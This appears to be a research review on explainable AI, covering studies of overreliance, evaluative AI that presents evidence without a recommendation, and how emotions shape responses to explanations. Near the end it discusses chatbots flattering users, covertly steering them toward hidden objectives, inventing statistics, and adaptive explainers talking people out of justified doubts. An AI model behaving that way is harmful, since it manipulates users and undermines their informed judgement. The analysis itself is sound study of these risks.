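Other researchers describe overreliance as an automatic bias, in which people take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, or settle on its answer before thinking about the question. If so, explanations should increase overreliance, or at least not reduce it, unless something forces people to think. The two accounts lead to different expectations about several of the results.

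| Result | If people weigh effort against reward | If overreliance is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| A larger bonus reduced overreliance | Expected | Not expected |
| Highlighted routes helped on large mazes but not small ones | Expected | Not expected |
| Written directions did not change overreliance | Expected | An increase would be more likely |
| Explanations increased reliance on wrong answers to factual and logic questions | No change expected | Expected |

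The maze results count against the idea that overreliance is inevitable. They do not rule out a weaker version of the bias view, in which people accept advice by default but can override the habit when they have a good enough reason, which could be a bonus.

The effort account explains harm less easily. If an explanation does not make checking easier, people can ignore it and be no worse off. The account can explain why explanations increase overreliance only if we also assume that they make the AI seem more accurate. In the calculation above, someone who comes to believe that the AI errs once in 20 questions, rather than once in 5, expects to gain 2.5 cents from a check instead of 10. They may then accept more wrong answers while weighing costs and benefits sensibly, given what they believe. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features known to affect trust, so their experiments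 were unlikely to show this effect.

People also sometimes fail to check advice when checking seems easy. The students in Skitka's flight simulation often followed wrong instructions that the gauges in front of them contradicted. Having to look away from their moving target may have made checking harder than it seemed, but effort is difficult to measure from outside. If researchers could explain every failure to check by pointing to some hidden effort, their explanation would be impossible to refute. The maze studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance what would make checking harder.

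People sometimes notice errors by comparing an output with their own expectations. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants after seeing each applicant's CV and a score from an AI. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Participants departed further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, and the clash between the score and their expectations partly accounted for this.

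Hunsicker and colleagues expected explanations to make the clash more obvious by pointing people to the relevant parts of the CV. Instead, people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. When scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. A low score may look less surprising once it comes with reasons. The researchers settled on expectations as the central link only after they had collected the data, so that part of their argument needs another test. The finding that explanations kept people closer to wrong scores does not depend on that part.

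Explanations may encourage and discourage scrutiny at the same time. In another experiment, published in 2026 in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI, with or without explanations of which features had affected its recommendation. They measured how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people replaced a wrong answer with a right recommendation.

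The shift in responsibility suggests a reason for overreliance that has little to do with whether people believe the AI. Someone who feels that a mistake would be the system's fault has less to gain from preventing it. However, the researchers varied only whether people saw explanations and just measured trust and responsibility, so some other difference between participants might explain both their feelings and their decisions.

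Most of these experiments used questions with right and wrong answers. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, point out that open-ended work has received less attention. They had 47 people write about a short story, sometimes with an AI's suggestions, and measured how closely the wording, structure and tone of the texts resembled those suggestions. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more. None of the suggestions was misleading, so the resemblance shows influence but not necessarily overreliance. It may also be harder to say what checking an essay would involve, because an essay has no single correct answer.

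### When clinicians disagree with the system

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, measured how long people took to decide, as a sign of scrutiny. They showed 23 healthcare professionals ten invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. A program recommended admitting each patient to hospital or sending them home. For the first five patients, participants saw only its score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw which features had contributed to the score and how the patient compared with earlier patients.

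| Median time to decide | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the program | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

When the program gave explanations, people took more than twice as long to disagree as to agree. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations made people think longer before they overruled the program, which could reduce automation bias. But the increase in the time people took to disagree, from 61 to 84 seconds, could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The evidence that explanations made agreement quicker is stronger (p = 0.04), as one would expect if a reassuring explanation stopped people from looking further. Participants had also had more practice by the time they saw explanations, which may have made them faster.

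The program wrongly recommended sending home one patient in each half. Without an explanation, 65% of participants followed the wrong recommendation, compared with 48% when they had one. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients had different medical problems, so one error may also have been easier to notice.

Both patients needed admission because of complications related to their cancer treatment, but the program assessed only how severe their COVID-19 was likely to be. Even an accurate chart of the features contributing to the score could not show the danger from those complications, so participants had to find it in the patients' notes.

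## Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

When an explanation defends a recommendation, people have to find the case against it themselves, as the professionals in Wysocki and colleagues' study had to do using the patients' notes. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that decision support should give people the evidence on both sides, usually without a recommendation. Miller had earlier urged XAI researchers to learn from how people explain things to one another, but he now doubts that even a good explanation of a recommendation is the right kind of help for many decisions.

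Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But they were choosing between imaginary friends and did not have to do the extra work that Prudence demands.

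Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster, including the contrastive explanations he had done much to promote. In his arthropod example, someone who expected a bee learns that the animal has no stinger and too few wings, but not that its six legs and five eyes fit a bee just as well as they fit a fly.

### Miller's reasons

Miller first argues that recommendations take control away from the person deciding. A doctor who suspects a different disease can ask why the system did not choose it, but gets no help checking whether the patient might have it. He also argues that a recommendation encourages fixation, in which people look for evidence that supports one answer and neglect the others.

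His third reason concerns how experts think. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction: a person notices something surprising, guesses at possible causes and judges how plausible they are. A doctor wants to find the cause of a patient's symptoms, but when an AI gives a recommendation with an explanation, the doctor also has to work out why the AI produced that output.

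Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This supports testing hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the first hypothesis has to come from a person. A system that recommended an answer and then gave the strongest evidence against it would also fit Rudolph's finding.

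Despite his title, Miller keeps much of XAI. He accepts that recommendations may work best when stakes are low, when time is short, or when an organisation makes a large number of decisions. Regulators and scientists still need explanations of how models work. Feature importance, similar past cases and contrastive explanations can supply evidence, and his four findings about explanation still apply. He intends his proposal for less frequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

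### Making people think before they accept advice

A less drastic remedy is cognitive forcing, which keeps the recommendation but adds a step to make people think. Hospitals already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who had to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

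One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these groups also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other participants got the same suggestions and explanations through one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- **On demand:** they saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button.
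- **Update:** they chose an answer, then saw the suggestions and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better without AI. Miller adds that overall performance did not differ significantly.

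Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found these designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore end up with the one that led them to accept wrong AI outputs most often.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, a stable trait reflecting how motivated someone is to make a mental effort. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing, so it may do least for the people least inclined to question advice.

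Miller compares cognitive forcing to Bluster pausing before he speaks. The person has to think, but the system still gives information only about its own recommendation. Miller also warns against treating intuition as a problem. Coderre and colleagues found in a gastroenterology study that intuitive diagnosis was more successful than working through hypotheses one by one.

### How evaluative AI works

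Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. He illustrates it with a prototype that helps a doctor identify a skin lesion:

1. The doctor provides an image and facts such as where on the body the lesion is.
2. The system considers seven conditions and highlights the plausible ones, without saying which is most likely. In the example it highlights three.
3. The doctor chooses a condition to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
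4. The system lists the evidence on both sides. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
5. The doctor examines other conditions in the same way, adds what they know about the patient, and decides.

Miller also wants the doctor to record the decision, the rejected alternatives and the evidence, including any evidence the system did not have. This would help a colleague who later has to reconsider the diagnosis.

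### The weight of evidence

To produce such a list, the system needs a way to calculate which facts support a hypothesis and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)]

The fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the evidence makes no difference.

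Suppose 60% of people with a disease have a sign, as do 15% of people without the disease. The sign is four times as common among people with the disease, so finding it has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39. Not finding it has a weight of ln (40/85), or about −0.75, so the sign's absence counts against the disease, but less strongly than its presence counts in favour.

The logarithm lets people add evidence instead of multiplying it. If 10% of patients have the disease, the odds before any examination are 1 to 9. The sign multiplies these odds by four. A second sign that is twice as common with the disease as without it then doubles them.

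| Evidence so far | Total weight | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First sign | 1.39 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Both signs | 2.08 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

Adding weights in this way assumes that the signs are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence. A system that counted the first sign twice would give odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, when the correct figure is 31%. Symptoms often occur together, so adding their weights can exaggerate the evidence.

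A hypothesis with a higher total weight can be less probable, because the total leaves out how common each condition is. A disease that affects 1% of patients and has a total weight of 3 has a probability of about 17%, while one that affects half of them and has a total weight of 1 has a probability of about 73%.

Le and colleagues suggest that people should also adjust the weights using their own knowledge. A model might learn, for example, that dense hair in an image is strong evidence about a skin lesion. A doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant should treat its weight as zero.

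### Testing evaluative AI on house prices

Le and colleagues compared evaluative AI with two alternatives in an experiment with 302 people. For each of 12 houses, participants divided 100 points among a low, medium and high price according to how likely they thought each was. They saw six features of each house, including its age, location and construction quality. A model had learned weights of evidence from sales records, and the researchers chose the houses so that its prediction was right for six and wrong for six.

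One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they did not know which price range the evidence was about. The third group, the evaluative group, also saw no prediction but could look at the evidence for each price range.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
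|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong (overreliance) | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right (underreliance) | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than the group that saw predictions (p < 0.001), but disagreed with somewhat more right ones (p = 0.001). The group that saw evidence for a hidden prediction also agreed with few wrong predictions, but it disagreed with many more right ones. Its members often ignored the evidence, presumably because they could not tell what it supported.

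Le and colleagues report that evaluative AI improved the accuracy of decisions, but they measured this with the Brier score, which combines accuracy and confidence. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two groups, but the differences were small. Someone who always reported 50% confidence in their preferred answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than any group's average. People in all three groups were therefore too confident.

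The evaluative group felt no more in control than the group that saw predictions, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked or trusted the system. This does not support Miller's argument about control, although each participant tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

In a second experiment, 95 other people judged the same houses and explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price range mentioned the evidence more often, while the others relied more on the features of the house. Several noticed that two price ranges had similar support, which a single recommendation would not have shown.

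### Clinicians who wanted to see what the model saw

Miller had experts in mind, not laypeople guessing house prices. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a team in Norway that was developing a system for hospital clinicians. The system uses a three-minute video of an infant's movements to estimate the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that is difficult to diagnose early. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants and saw its estimates only after they had decided on further treatment.

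The developers asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. The developers then showed them estimates without explanations. For the second infant, the system estimated a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, so she could check whether they were "thinking alike".

The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign. This gave the developers the idea for a graph showing the estimated risk in each five-second part of a video. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little by itself.

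For the eighth infant, the system estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and did another assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI, but it only partly fits Miller's description. The system still gave a risk score, and the graph showed where the risk seemed high, not which movements counted for or against a diagnosis. The clinicians supplied those reasons themselves. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this could create an illusion of understanding, because clinicians may assume the model's output was based on the same things they noticed.

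The study shows that clinicians used the graph to check estimates, but not that their decisions improved, because it does not compare the estimates with the infants' later diagnoses. Two of its four authors also took part in the project, and one may profit from the system.

### Evidence alongside a language model's verdict

Language-model systems can also give users evidence to inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two documents that the system had based its verdict on.

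One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, showing where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The rest saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change these rates.

People used the documents much more than they use ordinary links. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with chatbot answers, people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped because it made checking easier. Explanations partly replaced the documents. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one.

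Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system less used the documents more (r = −0.29), which suggests that some people check only when they are already suspicious.

Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this experiment, the source of the .425 correlation between trust and following the AI. That figure now looks less certain because Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. These are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, since the groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance.

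### Extra work and better machines

Evaluative AI takes more work to use. The participants judging house prices took no longer with it, but they had only three options and six features to consider. The Norwegian clinicians had to watch videos again, and Sporsem and colleagues warn that managers who expect AI to save time may be disappointed. Miller accepts that people may prefer a recommendation and even ignore the evidence. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, evidence will help only when it is easy enough to use. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggests that a good summary of the evidence could help even in medical emergencies, where staff have little time.

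A more serious problem arises when the AI is better at the task than the person using it. Le and colleagues' model was wrong about half of the houses, so almost anything that made people follow it less was likely to help. Showing people evidence for every price range instead of a recommendation reduced wrong acceptances by about 21 percentage points but increased wrong rejections by about 7. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price, and people behaved the same way however accurate the model was, the advantage of showing evidence would disappear once the model was right about 76% of the time. Under the same assumptions, people using a model that was right 95% of the time would do better with the recommendation, and might do best by always following it.

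Miller limits his proposal to decisions that a person is accountable for, but accountability does not make a decision more accurate. A better reason to withhold a recommendation is that the person may know something the system does not, as in Wysocki and colleagues' study.

### Who selects the evidence

A system can steer people without recommending anything, because its design determines which options it highlights, which facts it presents as evidence and how much weight it gives them. If the skin-lesion tool failed to highlight the right diagnosis, a doctor might never consider it. Leaving out a recommendation may also do little to hide the model's prediction. When all the options are equally likely beforehand, as in Le and colleagues' model, the prediction is the option with the highest total weight, which anyone can find by adding up the evidence.

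For one of the 12 houses in the experiments, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. The model's error had made the evidence wrong, and participants had no better source to check it against.

Accurate evidence can also mislead if someone selects only what suits them. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could persuade people by quoting documents out of context. In their study, they removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. A one-sided selection of figures might therefore seem especially trustworthy.

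Some researchers propose letting users change or challenge the evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes letting people correct the system's evidence or add their own. The system would then recalculate how well each hypothesis fits. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments that support or attack them in a form a program can process. A user could then challenge a particular argument, and several models built from different sources could present competing ones. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not present a tested system. Competing models would not expose an error they all shared, and users can correct the evidence only if they know enough to see what is wrong with it.

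## How a person's emotions affect what an explanation does

How people feel when they receive evidence may affect how well they use it. Someone who checks a symptom in a health app may be upset about a quarrel at home, frightened by the symptom, and then irritated by the app's explanation. The quarrel has nothing to do with the advice, but the irritation may be a response to a real fault in it. XAI researchers have mostly studied such feelings as conditions that help or hinder an explanation.

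Researchers usually rate feelings by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense they are. Fear and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal.

### Feelings people bring to the task

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany, who have repeatedly used a task in which a person chooses how much risk to take in a lottery. A virtual robot called Floka then suggests a level of risk based on information about the person, and the person can change their choice. In *Humans in XAI*, Lammert, Richter and colleagues (2024) gave 742 people this advice with one of four explanations or with none.

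| Explanation | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Transparent | Every feature behind the recommendation |
| Guided | Only the three most important features |
| Emotional | No features, but a reminder that emotions may have affected the person's choice |
| Authoritarian | No features, and a commanding tone |

People relied on the advice more when it came with the guided explanation than with the transparent one. Among those who followed the advice, people who received no explanation reported more trust than people who received a guided, emotional or authoritarian one. The explanations could have lowered the average trust among followers without reducing anyone's trust, by persuading some sceptics to follow the advice.

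In the lottery, the right amount of risk depends on how much risk a person likes to take, so researchers cannot simply mark the advice right or wrong. These experiments can show what makes people rely on advice more, but not whether they rely on it too much.

Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024) studied arousal using the same task and explanations in *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*. They divided participants at the median into a more aroused and a less aroused half, as Lammert describes in the doctoral thesis *Human Factors in XAI* (2025). The more aroused half gave the advice more weight when it came with a guided or emotional explanation than when it came with none. The less aroused half gave it more weight with no explanation than with a guided one. Valence had no consistent effect.

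Lammert suggests that aroused people have less capacity to process information and therefore benefit from a short explanation. But advice without an explanation is even shorter, so limited capacity alone cannot account for why they followed advice more when it was explained. The researchers also measured arousal rather than inducing it, so people who were more aroused may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the lottery.

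Lammert (2025) then studied anger, which technology often provokes, in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* The experiment made every participant angry before the lottery task, then gave them advice with a guided explanation, an emotional explanation or none. Before the advice, half of them also read a "nudge", an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment analytically. According to the thesis, angry people relied on the advice more when it came with either explanation, and the nudge increased their reliance further. Other members of the same research group, however, report that in this experiment the nudge affected people's emotions but had no significant effect on their decisions. Because the experiment had no calm participants for comparison, it cannot show whether anger changed the effect of the explanations.

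### Fear, happiness and memory

Feelings might also affect how much of an explanation people take in. Richter, Schütze and colleagues tested this with 43 people in *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*. Participants spent five minutes reliving a frightening or happy event. They then played the lottery and heard the robot explain how each of their questionnaire answers had affected its estimate of their taste for risk. It told some people, for example, that their left-leaning politics made them less likely to enjoy risk. Afterwards, the participants named the factors they remembered and said whether each had raised or lowered the estimate.

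The two groups did not differ significantly in what they remembered (p = 0.75) or in how well they understood it (p = 0.17). An earlier report by the same researchers, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), found a nearly significant difference in understanding among 24 students (p = 0.07), but the evidence for it was weaker in the larger sample. The subject of an explanation mattered more. People were more likely to recall what they had heard about their gender, health, politics and worries about the economy.

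These results provide little evidence about fear and happiness themselves, because the two groups rated their feelings as equally pleasant. The only difference was that the frightened group was more aroused.

A programming error in the study caused the robot to give most participants a wrong explanation of one feature, their attitude to the future. Some people objected aloud, though some also objected to correct explanations. On the features that people thought were wrong, the frightened group showed less understanding than the happy group (p = 0.04). Richter and colleagues suggest that noticing an error raised arousal that was already high. However, their analysis treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

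Another weakness of the measure of understanding is that it compared people's answers with what the robot had told them, so someone who remembered a wrong explanation would score higher than someone who noticed the error. On the feature the robot explained wrongly, 80% of the frightened group gave the answer that matched its explanation, compared with 57% of the happy group.

### Feelings that arise during the task

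Richter and colleagues also filmed participants and used a program to estimate arousal from their faces. Participants understood an explanation less well when the program detected a sudden rise in arousal during it (p = 0.02). By the reported figures, one such rise was associated with about 27% lower odds of a correct answer. This analysis did account for each person giving several answers. The link between these rises and memory was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

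Arousal may have interfered with understanding, or people may have reacted because they did not understand. Someone who hears that their life satisfaction makes them cautious, and cannot see why, might well raise their eyebrows. The system should calm the person down if arousal caused the confusion, but explain the point better if the confusion came first.

Guerdan, Raymond and Gunes (2021), in *Toward Affective XAI*, tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. They analysed videos of 25 people steering across a grid while avoiding computer-controlled agents that moved around it. Each person played at one difficulty level, once with explanations of the agents' behaviour and once without. The team that collected the data had already found that explanations reduced collisions on the hard level and increased them on the easy one.

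Guerdan and colleagues expected explanations to make people's facial expressions more positive on the hard level and more negative on the easy one. On the hard level, people raised their inner eyebrows less when they had explanations (p = 0.03), which the researchers took as a sign of less fear or surprise. They concluded that the results supported their prediction for the hard level but not the one for the easy level. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (Schütze, Richter and Wrede, 2025) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that explanations of easy tasks cause negative feelings.

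The evidence is weak even for the supported prediction. Only seven people played the hard level. The researchers tested 11 facial measures at each of three levels, and two of the 33 tests were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance.

Their comparison of programs also shows how hard it is to read feelings from a face. Two closely related programs gave similar estimates of arousal and valence, but their estimates of sadness and surprise hardly agreed at all, and nobody had labelled the videos by hand to establish which program was right. Estimated arousal was slightly higher after collisions, but also just before people reached the goal, so high arousal alone does not reveal whether something has gone wrong.

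### Feelings about the explanation itself

In *Affective Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Development of Trust*, Bernardo and Seva had 123 participants classify pictures of animals and plants with help from an AI that explained its recommendations. After each picture, participants rated how the explanation made them feel, how much they trusted the system and how satisfied they were with the explanation. Those who felt happily surprised or trusting reported more trust and satisfaction, and accepted more recommendations. Those who felt dismayed or suspicious were less satisfied.

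In interviews, participants said their feelings came mainly from the explanation's design rather than its information. If that is right, a more attractive layout could raise trust without giving people a better reason to trust. But participants may be wrong about what caused their feelings, and the study did not vary the design separately from the information.

Bernardo and Seva's results do not support their conclusion that only positive emotions can produce trust and reliance. They measured emotions and trust together, so trust may have caused the good feelings, and one of their groups of emotions was itself "trusting". Some students also kept following Jones and colleagues' misleading advisor despite rating it poorly, which suggests that people can rely on a system without feeling good about it.

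Unpleasant feelings could be a sign that an explanation worked. Some participants were satisfied with an explanation even though it caused negative emotions, because it helped them understand the AI's limitations. A designer who removes every explanation that causes discomfort might remove the ones that prevent overreliance.

### A system that responds to arousal

Schütze and colleagues propose a system that adapts its explanations to the person's emotional state. They start from research on conversation, in which speakers check that a listener has understood one point before they go on to the next. Floka explains one feature at a time, and the person can pass through three stages for each:

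1. **Arousal:** a program watches the person's face, and a smartwatch can measure their heart rate. If the system detects no reaction, it goes on to the next feature.
2. **Understanding:** if it detects a reaction, the system asks whether there is a problem and starts a dialogue, run by a language model. It may repeat the point, rephrase it, draw a contrast or change the focus.
3. **Agreement:** the system asks whether the person has strong reservations about the feature. If so, it can show what it would have recommended without that feature.

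After the last feature, the person makes a final decision.

To detect a reaction, the system calculates how far the current level of arousal is from its recent average:

z = (current arousal − recent average) / recent standard deviation

It counts any z-score above 2.5 as a reaction and uses a half-second window to catch brief expressions. For example, if arousal has averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a reading of 0.32 gives z = 3 and starts a dialogue.

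Richter and colleagues used the same rule in their experiment, and it detected at least one reaction during about half of the explanations. A system that stopped to ask about each reaction would interrupt people often. Lammert describes an earlier experiment by the same research group in which anxious participants' heart rates rose more than happy participants' did, but a different face-reading program could not tell the anxious and happy participants apart.

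A system that waits for arousal will also miss people who wrongly feel they understand, like many in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, because they have no reason to look surprised. Asking everyone to predict an output now and then would check understanding better, though it takes more of their time.

Schütze and colleagues say their model fits the theory that people perform best at a medium level of arousal. Their own data show only that more reactions went with less understanding. They have not yet tested the model but plan to do so in a controlled study.

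### Helping people understand or steering them to agree

In the agreement stage, a system that aims to remove irritation could keep rephrasing its explanation until it talks people out of justified doubts. In the case of the programming error, participants who objected to the wrong explanation were right, and the model would have responded to their surprise by starting a dialogue. If the language model knew only the faulty output, it could do little except explain the mistake more persuasively.

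Schütze and colleagues write that the user need not agree, and that the goal is to provide enough information for a well-informed decision. They also recognise that an objection to a feature such as gender may be justified, because the data behind it may be biased or outdated. Recalculating the recommendation without the feature treats the objection as a possible correction and shows the user how much the recommendation depends on that feature. In the experiments, each feature adds one point or nothing to the score, so leaving one out changes the score by at most one point.

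People could also misuse this option by removing an accurate predictor because it is unflattering, which would make the advice more agreeable but less reliable. The system should at least show whether the evidence for the feature is weak or the person merely dislikes it.

Whether the dialogue helps or steers a person depends largely on when it ends. If it ends once the person can say what the feature did, then understanding the feature and still disagreeing counts as a success. But if it ends only when the person agrees or calms down, disagreement becomes a fault for the system to fix. The same cameras and language model could serve either purpose, and a company that measured success by how often customers followed its advice would have a reason to use them for steering.

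Increasing reliance is already an aim of this research. Lammert's thesis is subtitled "Enhancing User Reliance Through Emotional Alignment in Decision-Making", although Lammert also warns that explanations should not encourage uncritical acceptance. The lottery experiments show why that warning matters. Aroused people followed the advice more when they were told that their feelings might have influenced their choice, which is a reason to doubt themselves but not a reason to think the advice is good.

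An experiment could separate the two effects by asking questions with right answers and giving wrong advice on some of them. Adapting to people's emotions would be helping them if it increased their acceptance of right advice but not of wrong advice, and only making them more compliant if it increased both by the same amount.

### Has XAI assumed a rational user?

XAI research includes a large body of work on cognitive biases, which Schütze and colleagues mention, including Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with cognitive forcing. Miller's survey was also largely about the biased ways people select and judge explanations. Yet Schütze and colleagues say that XAI research has "traditionally focused on rational users". They cite researchers' efforts to give people relevant information and protect them from biases such as confirmation bias, but researchers who try to protect people from biases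 are not assuming that people are rational.

The narrower charge that XAI researchers have focused much more on errors in thinking than on feelings is more convincing. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, explain overreliance by the effort and reward of checking, and do not treat fear or anger separately. Their explanation could still be right, since a frightened person might also weigh effort against reward but find checking harder.

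Research on emotion seems to be a small part of the field, though most of the evidence for this comes from people who study emotion and have some reason to stress the gap. Richter and colleagues describe a "surprising lack of knowledge" about how emotions affect explanations. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, say that few studies have compared rational and affective explanations across driving situations. They showed 270 people videos of a self-driving car that gave one kind of explanation or none. Suh and colleagues' count gives some independent support. They found that few XAI papers test explanations on people, which any study of how explanations make people feel has to do.

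Guerdan and colleagues cite work from 2017 on artificial agents that explained their actions by referring to goals and emotions, but the emotions were the agent's, not the listener's. In October 2025, Richter and colleagues presented their study at a workshop in Bologna on "Multimodal, Affective and Interactive eXplainable AI". Much of the experimental work still comes from one group of collaborators using one lottery and one virtual robot, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to a patient reading a diagnosis or an applicant who has just been refused a loan.

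## Emotional influence by AI and what explanations reveal of it

An AI output influences a person emotionally when it arouses feelings that change their beliefs, choices or trust. Suppose Dana leaves her sister out of a family dinner after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. It replies, "You were protecting your peace, and that took real courage." If the reply makes Dana feel proud and understood, and she decides not to apologise because of those feelings, it has influenced her emotionally.

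The chatbot could have persuaded Dana with reasons instead, for example by saying that her sister had asked for some distance. Dana could then consider whether that was true and whether it justified leaving her sister out. Reasons and feelings often work together. A doctor's warning may frighten a smoker and also give them a good reason to stop, and there is nothing wrong with frightening them if the fear matches the danger.

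Manipulation differs from emotional influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. It defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them. A chatbot may flatter Dana only because training rewarded replies that people liked, which would be emotional influence without a hidden objective. Manipulation can also involve little emotion. For example, a chatbot trying to sell Dana a counselling app could invent a statistic about how many therapists recommend it.

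### Trust that rests on warmth

A reply can change how Dana feels about the chatbot as well as about her sister. Affective trust rests on feelings about the system and a sense that it means well, while cognitive trust rests on judgements of its ability and reliability. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) presents a questionnaire that measures the two separately.

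The researchers took adjectives from earlier research on trust and paired each with its opposite, making 33 pairs. They then asked people to read descriptions of human and AI agents, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi, and rate each agent on a five-point scale between the two adjectives. They analysed 151 people's ratings using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer alike, and the pairs fell into two groups. They dropped six pairs that did not clearly belong to either group, including "insincere–sincere", and kept 27.

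| | Pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 18 | unreliable–reliable, incompetent–competent, dishonest–honest |
| Affective trust | 9 | apathetic–empathetic, ignoring–caring, rude–cordial |

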